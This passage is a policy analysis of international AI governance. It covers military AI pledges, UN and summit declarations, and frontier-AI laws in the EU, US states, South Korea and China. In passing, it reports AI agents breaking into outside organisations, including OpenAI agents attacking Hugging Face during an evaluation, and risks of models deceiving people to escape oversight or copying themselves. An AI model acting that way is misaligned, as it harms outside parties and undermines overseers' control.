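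These results do not show that a model would recommend nuclear war to a real president. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and Payne wrote both the scenarios and the list of actions. A list with many nuclear options may encourage a player to use them. The models may have treated the exercise as a game to win, since nothing in it could hurt anyone. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

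Payne's experiment also had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how 214 national security experts and several language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on the whole but differed significantly on individual actions. A leader would therefore get sensible advice from such a model much of the time, and so might come to trust it without knowing on which questions it would differ from the experts.

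### What the two militaries allow themselves

Since 2012 the Pentagon has had a directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator can exercise that judgment by choosing where and when to switch a weapon on, without approving each target. Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some types, such as weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The directive is an internal rule, so an administration can change it without asking Congress.

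The current administration wants the military to use more autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Earlier that year, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because the company would not let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limit, though a spokesman said at the time that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress has not passed either.

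China has not published anything equivalent to the Pentagon's directive. In papers submitted to UN talks, it has called for human control but defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly. A 2018 paper lists five features of such a weapon: it is lethal, it works without human intervention from start to finish, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that go beyond what humans expected. Few commanders would want a weapon like that, and a drone swarm with an off switch would not meet the definition. In 2022 China called weapons with these features "unacceptable" and said that other autonomous weapons could be acceptable if humans kept control of them.

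The Chinese armed forces are also investing in this area. Chen passed over AI at the briefing but advertised a December air show in Zhuhai where the air force would have a section on unmanned combat. Unmanned aircraft are not necessarily autonomous, since a pilot can fly them remotely. But an enemy can jam a radio link, which gives both air forces a strong reason to build aircraft that can keep operating without one.

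### Votes on military AI

Governments have debated military AI mainly in the UN General Assembly and at REAIM, a series of conferences on responsible AI in the military domain that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The General Assembly's resolutions on the subject are not binding.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
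| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, committee vote, November 2023 | For | Abstained |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Against, after voting for a similar text in 2024 | Not among the opponents |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Did not support |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

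The American position changed clearly after Trump took office. The 2025 resolution on military AI mainly called for more discussion, including a three-day meeting. The United States was one of five countries that opposed it, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association. In its explanation of vote, the United States said the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* quotes a further American objection to centralised control over the country's "warfighters".

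Washington has held to this position in 2026. Klare (2026) reports that the United States was among the countries that did not attend the three-day meeting in Geneva in June. In October, American diplomats told a General Assembly committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

The vote on nuclear command is the hardest to reconcile with what Biden and Xi agreed in Lima. The resolution addressed the risks of building AI into the systems that leaders use to command nuclear forces and communicate with them, so it covered some of what Biden and Xi had left out. It received 118 votes in favor and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will reports that nuclear-armed states voted against it or abstained, so neither the United States nor China supported it. The two governments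 can agree that a human should decide on nuclear use and still refuse to discuss with other countries the systems that inform that decision.

China's record on human control is less consistent than Xi's statements about it. China abstained in a 2023 United Nations vote on autonomous weapons, as did Iran, Israel and North Korea. It joined the first REAIM text but not the next two. The third, declared in A Coruña, Spain, contained 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Although it was not binding, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, Reuters reported in February 2026. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself while its adversaries remain unrestricted. Governments that still want common rules plan to meet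 in Nairobi in April 2027.

A treaty on autonomous weapons has wide support. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records that a resolution towards one passed in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. But the negotiations take place in Geneva under a convention on conventional weapons, where any member can block a decision. On 21 November 2026, the members agreed to work on rules by 2028. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to Russian opposition. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel also opposed binding commitments, and that the text leaves open whether any rules would be legally binding.

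This happened less than a day after Bessent told an American audience that machines should not launch major military operations on their own. The two American positions are compatible because the administration is willing to state a principle alongside Xi but does not want a legal rule that other countries could use to judge its weapons.

### Whether a cheap pledge is worth having

Sceptics can fairly say that the United States and China gave up nothing by making the Lima promise. The United States had already adopted a stricter policy in 2022. China's Communist Party treats command of the armed forces as a basis of its rule, so its leaders are unlikely to let a machine start a nuclear war. Even Perimeter, the system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to order retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, reportedly left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. If neither government wanted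 to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons, both would have behaved the same way without the promise.

The United States and China have made a similar pledge before. In June 1998, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could verify that the other had complied, and a crew could re-aim a missile within minutes. The pledge had value as a public gesture, but it didn't change how either country planned for war.

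But what a government wants can change. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is building satellites and radars that would let it launch its missiles before incoming ones land. A country that plans to do this has only minutes to decide, which makes it more attractive to hand more of the process to machines. A leader who wanted to do so would now have to break a published commitment, and officers who opposed the idea could cite that commitment. The promise can therefore have a modest benefit even if it required no sacrifice in 2024.

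A stated norm can also calm each country's fears about the other. If American planners thought China might automate its launch decision, they would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, and Chinese planners could worry about the United States in the same way. The Lima sentence gives both countries only a little reassurance, because neither can inspect the other's command software. American officials took about a year to get China's agreement, which suggests that China saw some disadvantage in agreeing, even if only that it gave Washington something it wanted.

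The Shenzhen understanding is different because both armies do want autonomy in conventional weapons. A rule that a human must approve each target would slow them down and require more staff, and they might lose aircraft when an enemy jams their radio links. The understanding is easy for both sides to accept only as long as nobody defines "major" or "involved". Once officials try to define these words, the two defence ministries will have strong reasons to keep the definitions loose, and neither has yet publicly taken responsibility for the text.

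An easier next step would be to extend the Lima commitment to cover warning and advice. The United States accepted the necessary wording in 2022. China would have to accept a phrase from a document it did not endorse in Seoul, but it would not have to give up any conventional weapons.

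## What the wider group of countries has agreed

Almost every government has endorsed some international text on AI since 2023. Most are summit declarations, several are non-binding UN General Assembly resolutions, and one is a treaty. None prohibits companies from building or releasing a frontier model.

Governments vote on military AI separately, so the table covers only the main civilian texts.

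| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Wording on frontier risk | Level of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Shared concern, with a promise to cooperate on research |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it | None specific to frontier models | Shared principle |
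| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | General support for AI safety | Shared principle |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | "Severe" risks, with examples | Shared principle, with a promise to work on thresholds |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | 10 on the first day, including the EU; more since | Signed under Biden | Did not sign | None; it concerns human rights and democracy | Shared principle, binding on states that ratify |
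| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 | Refused | Signed | None on severe harm | Shared principle |
| UN resolution on a scientific panel and a dialogue, August 2025 | All UN members, without a vote | Did not block it | Supported it | None; scientists are to assess the risks | Working procedure |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | Endorsed | Endorsed | General support for secure and trusted AI | Shared principle |
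| APEC leaders' Shenzhen Outlook, November 2026 | 21 economies | Joined | Hosted | None; it mentions scams, data breaches and malicious use | Shared concern |

### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and warns of its dangers further down. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) quotes the signatories' warning of potential "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, whose abilities are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them. The Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade counted 28 countries and the EU among the signatories. The UK government's list includes Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, so the concern went well beyond the countries that build frontier models.

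The governments that signed promised to cooperate on research, share information and keep talking. These promises demanded little and would have been hard to break, but they did lead to the *International AI Safety Report*.

Governments were more specific at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration on 21 May, and that 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day. The ministers gave examples of severe risks, such as a model helping a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons, or escaping human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also promised to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready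 for the following summit in France.

China took part in the ministers' meeting but signed neither text. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined 15 others in a separate set of voluntary commitments. The companies promised to publish their own risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This promise, made by companies rather than governments, is still the closest any of the summits has come to a limit.

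### Paris and New Delhi

France dropped "safety" from the title of its February 2025 summit and called it the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on making AI open, inclusive and sustainable. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety, but the only risk they promised to keep addressing was that AI could make information less reliable. The statement did not include the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

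The United States and Britain both refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. So the French lost Britain's signature by weakening the language on severe risk, and still did not get the American one.

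A year later, India got both the United States and China to back a declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that negotiators missed the expected Friday deadline and produced the text late on Saturday, and that 88 countries and international organisations backed it. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), an Indian government-backed page, later gave the number as 91. Both totals include organisations, so they are not directly comparable with the count at Bletchley.

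The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as reproduced by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, centers on the participants' belief that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary principles under seven headings. One covers secure and trusted AI, while most of the others concern access, skills, science and growth. Vikaspedia also notes the declaration's emphasis on respect for national sovereignty, which makes it easy for any government to endorse the rest.

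During the same summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government could endorse the declaration the next day because it imposed no rules. The companies' promises had also moved away from limits on AI. In Seoul they had promised to hold back dangerous models, and in New Delhi they promised to publish more about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Both are useful, but neither stops a company from releasing a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

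### The Council of Europe convention

The only treaty in the table is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025.

A state that ratifies the convention must make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. It must assess risks to all three, give people who suffer serious violations a way to complain, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It reports its progress to a conference of the parties, but there are no inspectors.

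The convention exempts much of what matters for frontier AI. States do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet in use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights or democracy. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of that kind. For private companies, a state can either apply the convention's rules directly or take "other appropriate measures", a phrase negotiators added largely to satisfy the United States.

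States must ratify the convention, not just sign it, to become parties. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it was still short of that number at the start of 2026. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but the Trump administration has shown no interest in ratifying. China did not take part in the negotiations. The convention is the most binding of the nine texts, but for now it places no duties on the United States or China, the two countries that matter most.

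### The UN's panel and dialogue

At the UN, the United States and China began by co-sponsoring each other's resolutions on AI. The General Assembly adopted the American one, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, in March 2024, and the Chinese one, on helping poorer countries develop AI, that July. Neither set limits on AI, though the American resolution called on states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, and left each state to decide which systems those were.

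That September, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a UN plan for digital cooperation, to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. Negotiators led by Costa Rica and Spain spent months working out the details, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with no more than two from any country. They serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. Each year they summarize the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but can't tell governments how to respond. The panel covers only civilian AI, and it cannot demand information from companies or test unreleased models.

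The UN panel gives most governments a way to learn about developments in AI without relying on American or Chinese companies. Much of its work will overlap with the *International AI Safety Report*, which focuses more narrowly on general-purpose AI, started earlier and already has an established process. But nearly every country had a say in creating the UN panel, so its findings should be harder to dismiss as the view of a few rich countries.

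The United States allowed the resolution through in 2025 but voted against appointing the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China and most American allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although two of the scientists on it were American.

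The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a two-day annual meeting that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, scientists and campaigners can take part. The meeting's outcome is a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, so delegates at the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, had no text to adopt. The panel was due to present its first report there, and delegates could respond to it. There is no sign that any government took on a new obligation at the session.

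The UN Security Council could do more, because its decisions can bind every member state. In 2004 it required all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, without waiting for each country to sign a treaty. None of the five permanent members vetoed this. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the Council about the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported. The Council does not appear to have adopted anything as a result. It had also discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025 without passing a resolution.

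### The argument over words in Shenzhen

APEC, the forum of 21 Pacific economies whose leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, has no power to bind its members. But the United States and China both belong to it, and China held the chair in 2026, so the leaders' text is a fair test of what the two countries could accept alongside others. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports that observers had expected China to promote AI regulation. In their 23-point document, the leaders only praised APEC's efforts to move discussions forward, such as its AI initiative. They had adopted that initiative a year earlier, and its opening paragraph is about innovation, productivity and growth.

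Two days before the leaders met, Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of the preparatory talks, said that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, including its safe deployment, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026) suggests that the negotiations were less settled. Taiwan's delegation said that China had hoped members would agree on the text by the evening of the 17th, but they had not. The main disputes were over concepts and terms, including whether to write "AI" or "SI". The delegation added that this was not simply a quarrel between the United States and China, and that APEC members bargain until the last minute in most years.

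The dispute seems to have affected the outcome. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported on 16 November that China had proposed a statement on the digital economy, AI and human well-being that would also deal with the risks of unsafe development. UDN's list of what the leaders adopted includes a statement on how emerging technologies promote jobs and prosperity. This is probably the same document under a new title that leaves out "AI".

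The sentence on risk changed in a similar way. In July, APEC ministers acknowledged "the deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies" (APEC, 2026). TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime* quotes the leaders' warning in November about misuse of "digital and emerging technologies". But Xinhua's Chinese summary, relayed by UDN, does mention AI. The Chinese and English versions may differ, or Xinhua may have added the word. UDN's reporters could not check because the page on APEC's website returned an error.

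Whichever version is right, the TASS headline overstates the agreement. The leaders encouraged each economy to address potential risks, listing data breaches, online scams and malicious use. They did not mention weapons or loss of control. The title was also modest. A source told Reuters that the Chinese hosts had chosen to call the text an "Outlook" instead of the usual "Declaration".

### The American objection to global rules

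Trump told the same meeting that "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to be careful with its "bad elements". He feared that rules would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", according to VOA.

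Trump's officials make a fuller case against international control of AI. Kratsios has argued at the UN and in New Delhi that AI cannot deliver its benefits if international bureaucracies control it. Most UN members have no frontier developers, so they could vote for restrictions whose burden would fall almost entirely on American companies. Vance worried in Paris that authoritarian governments would use AI, and partnerships around it, to gain power over others. Any body that needs the consent of 193 states will also move slowly, while models change every few months.

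Supporters of global rules usually reply that the harm crosses borders. The Bletchley signatories, including the United States, wrote that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". A strict American law would not stop a Chinese model from helping someone in a third country build a weapon. Supporters can also point to aviation. In 1944 the United States invited other governments to Chicago, where they founded what became the International Civil Aviation Organization. It sets minimum safety standards, which national authorities enforce, and American aircraft makers have sold planes under those standards for decades. But engineers understand why planes crash much better than anyone understands why a model misbehaves, so an AI body would be able to set fewer standards at first.

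The administration accepts some international agreements on AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before Trump's speech. They agreed to protect sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and the supply chains behind AI. These protections may make a dangerous model harder to steal, but they do not address the release of one by a company in a signatory country.

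The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members, even though the panel only writes reports. The American case against a world regulator with powers over all AI is strong, but no such regulator is being proposed. The United States may have opposed the panel because it fears that reports will lead to rules later, as the UN climate panel's assessments helped bring about climate treaties. That fear is reasonable, but acting on it means refusing a source of evidence because of what others might do with it.

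### China's proposals

Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Xi (2025) told APEC leaders in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at Session II* that he hoped the organisation would foster cooperation on "development strategies, governance rules and technological standards". He also offered to work with APEC members to narrow the gap between economies that have AI and those that do not. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* adds that the organisation could be based in Shanghai. Trump had flown home before the meeting.

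Many developing countries have good reason to like the idea. They were largely absent from the Seoul leaders' declaration, and their first concern is often that they can't afford chips or skilled people. An offer of access could also win their support for safety rules. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted a similar exchange in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to acquire them and gaining a right to peaceful nuclear technology. They also had to accept inspections, which Xi has not suggested for AI.

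Critics see the new organisation as a Chinese bid for influence. Its host can shape its staff and agenda, and companies whose methods become the international standard gain an advantage in export markets. A separate body also seems inconsistent with China's insistence that the UN should be the main forum. China can answer that many UN agencies are based in Western countries without taking orders from them. China's influence would depend on the organisation's voting rules and on who funds it.

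China has proposed few limits on AI, which is a bigger weakness for anyone who wants them. Xi calls for AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but his description of the organisation includes no power to restrain a member's developers. China also stayed out of the Seoul statement, which had the most specific language on severe risk. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC*, Xi (2026), as host, asked members to cooperate "where conditions allow" and to "accommodate the comfort level of all parties". He was talking about development in general, but a safety agreement based on that principle would let any member refuse whatever it found burdensome.

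As long as the United States rejects global governance of AI outright, China can support it in general terms without having to show which limits it would accept. China benefits from this whether or not it wants strict rules. If the United States proposed a short, specific list of limits, it would find out which ones China would accept.

### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

Scientists and campaigners have asked for much more than governments have agreed to. In May 2023 hundreds of them, including Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement didn't call for any particular policy. In September 2025, at the opening of the General Assembly, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with robust enforcement. More than 200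 prominent people backed it, including ten Nobel laureates. Its examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval. Less than four weeks before that deadline, no government appears to have opened negotiations on such an agreement.

A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

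The demand has since reached Congress. After Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November about the danger of losing control to superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. Wang wanted only for researchers to leave what he called the default path, a step that requires no government action.

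A ban on superintelligence is difficult partly because nobody can say in advance which training run will produce one. Campaigners answer that a law can instead restrict something measurable, such as training compute, and they accept that it will sometimes stop a harmless model. Opponents also say that a ban would delay medicines and other benefits. That would be a real loss, and how much it should count against a ban depends on how likely a disaster is, which experts disagree about widely. Red lines sacrifice fewer benefits, since few legitimate products need a model that copies itself, but each line still needs a definition that a company's lawyers can't evade.

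Governments can also fail to ban something they agree is wrong. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning human beings. Hardly anyone defended such cloning, but the United States and others wanted the treaty to also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which countries such as Britain allowed. After more than three years of argument, the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead in 2005, by only 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. An AI treaty could fail the same way if some governments insist that it also cover surveillance, copyright or chips.

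### What the public thinks

In early 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. It interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States and about 3,600 inside it. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned.

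These answers do not measure support for a treaty, because the question was about daily life, and someone worried about a job or a child's homework would give the same answer as someone worried about bioweapons. Respondents were also not asked what they would give up for more safety. China was not among the 25 countries.

High public concern about AI doesn't determine what a government does. Half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited, one of the highest shares in the survey, yet their government is the firmest opponent of global rules. In South Korea, which hosted the summit with the strongest wording on severe risk, only 16% said the same. Voters choose between candidates on many issues, so a president can ignore one that ranks below prices or immigration without losing much support.

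Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. A person can want limits on AI and still oppose an agreement that depends on the United States or China complying. Governments also doubt each other's compliance, and they have companies and armies to protect.

### Whether there is a growing consensus

Vikaspedia presents the New Delhi endorsements as a "broad-based global consensus", which is accurate about the number of governments taking part. Far more countries discuss AI together than in 2023, and most of them agree that poorer countries should share in the benefits and that someone independent should study the risks. The UN panel is an important addition because it has members and a yearly deadline, so it can outlast the summit that created it.

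Governments' wording on severe AI risk grew stronger between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, then weakened in Paris and has not recovered. The danger did not recede over that period. AI agents broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026, but a few months later APEC's leaders were warning about online scams. The weaker wording more likely has political causes, as Trump replaced Biden, and France and India both wanted their summits to attract investment. Governments have mostly stopped repeating the Bletchley warning, but it remains formally in place because none has formally withdrawn its signature, and the Paris signatories praised the Bletchley summit.

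Agreements with more signatories tend to carry weaker duties. In 2024, under the same US administration, 27 countries and the EU agreed on a text that described severe risks in detail, while the resolution accepted by the whole UN did not. The Council of Europe got a small group to accept legal obligations. But APEC, with only 21 members, produced the weakest text of all, and the United States did not sign the Paris statement despite its mild wording. The nine texts span two US administrations and each had a different host, so nobody can cleanly separate these influences from the effect of group size.

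Which countries sign probably matters more than how many. To get both the United States and China to sign, a summit host currently has to leave out limits on AI. Since Bletchley, no civilian text that both countries accepted has contained a specific warning about catastrophic harm. The United States supported the detailed statement in Seoul, but China did not sign it. The next AI summit that both governments supported was in New Delhi, where the commitments were voluntary.

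## Whether national laws set the same limits

Enforceable laws constrain AI developers more than anything the summits have produced. California's attorney general can sue a company that ignores the state's law on frontier models for up to $1 million per violation, whereas there is no penalty for ignoring the New Delhi Declaration. If the main AI powers had similar enough laws, these could achieve some of what a treaty would, without anyone having to negotiate one.

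National laws can be compared by which models they cover, what a developer must do before release, how fast it must report incidents, and whether an authority can stop a model.

| Place | In force | Models covered | Before release | Incident deadline | Power to stop a model | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Above 10^25 FLOP, plus others the Commission adds | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Yes, on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
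| US federal government | No frontier AI statute | None | Nothing mandatory | None | No specific power | None |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
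| Illinois | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California | Disclosure statement and report on the model | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | No | As in New York |
| South Korea | 22 January 2026 | From 10^26 FLOP, if the model also meets two other tests | Assess and reduce risks, send the results to the ministry | No fixed number of days | Can order a company to end a violation | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
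| China | August 2023, with later additions | Public services; no compute threshold | Security assessment and registration | None specific to AI; 4 hours or less for serious cyber incidents | Yes, for public services | Depends on the law broken |

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also place a model below that threshold in this category because of its abilities or number of users, and a developer can argue that its model does not belong there. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

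Nobody could enforce these duties for the first year. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The Commission's online guide to the Act describes these powers under *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*. The Commission can request documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and ask for access to the source code. It can then request that the developer reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses a request can face the fine shown in the table.

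This is the strongest power over frontier models in any of the seven places, but it applies only to the EU market, so a company could withdraw a model from Europe and go on developing and selling it elsewhere. Recalling an open-weight model would achieve little once people had copied it. The Act also exempts systems built only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission does not appear to have forced any model off the market so far, and it might hesitate to use the power against a leading American company.

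The Act sets no exact deadline for reporting incidents, but a code of practice does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused to. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

### Washington's accord and the three state laws

The US Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, so nobody can fine a company for breaking it.

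Even without an AI statute, the federal government can press a company to limit who uses its models. In June the Commerce Department asked Anthropic, on national security grounds, to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The restrictions later ended. A one-off request like this gives other developers no standard to follow.

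California filled some of the gap with Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Cal OES, 2025). The law requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how it defines, tests for and responds to dangerous capabilities (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, which matters because a model can cause harm before its release.

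The company decides how much risk is too much. California can penalise it for breaking its own framework, but not for writing a lax one. The company can also loosen the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited" and questions whether a law centred on disclosure is enough for catastrophic risk.

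New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, copies most of California's definitions and duties. It mainly adds a shorter reporting deadline and a disclosure statement. The final text from the New York State Senate bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The statement covers little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state does not judge whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

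Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the audit report with sensitive parts removed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and guarantees the auditor access to unredacted documents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's guide, says Illinois is the first state to require such audits. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

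These state laws may not last. The White House has tried to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the executive order behind this campaign does not itself override any state law; that would take a court ruling or further federal action. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said Congress and the president should be passing something similar but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported.

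### South Korea's high threshold and low fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, but only if they also use the most advanced technology and could have a major effect on people's lives, safety or rights. Their developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for monitoring and responding to accidents. The science ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop breaking the law.

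The fine of 30 million won would be negligible for any company able to train such a model, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A ministry order or bad publicity would probably matter more. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no fines and relies entirely on these softer pressures.

### What China's rules control

Chinese companies face legal restrictions on AI, although opponents of regulation in the United States often argue that rules would slow American companies while China's went ahead without any. For public chatbots, China's restrictions are tighter than those in any American state. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their service before offering the Chinese public generative AI that could influence opinion. They give the authorities information about their training data and test results, and officials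 also test the model themselves.

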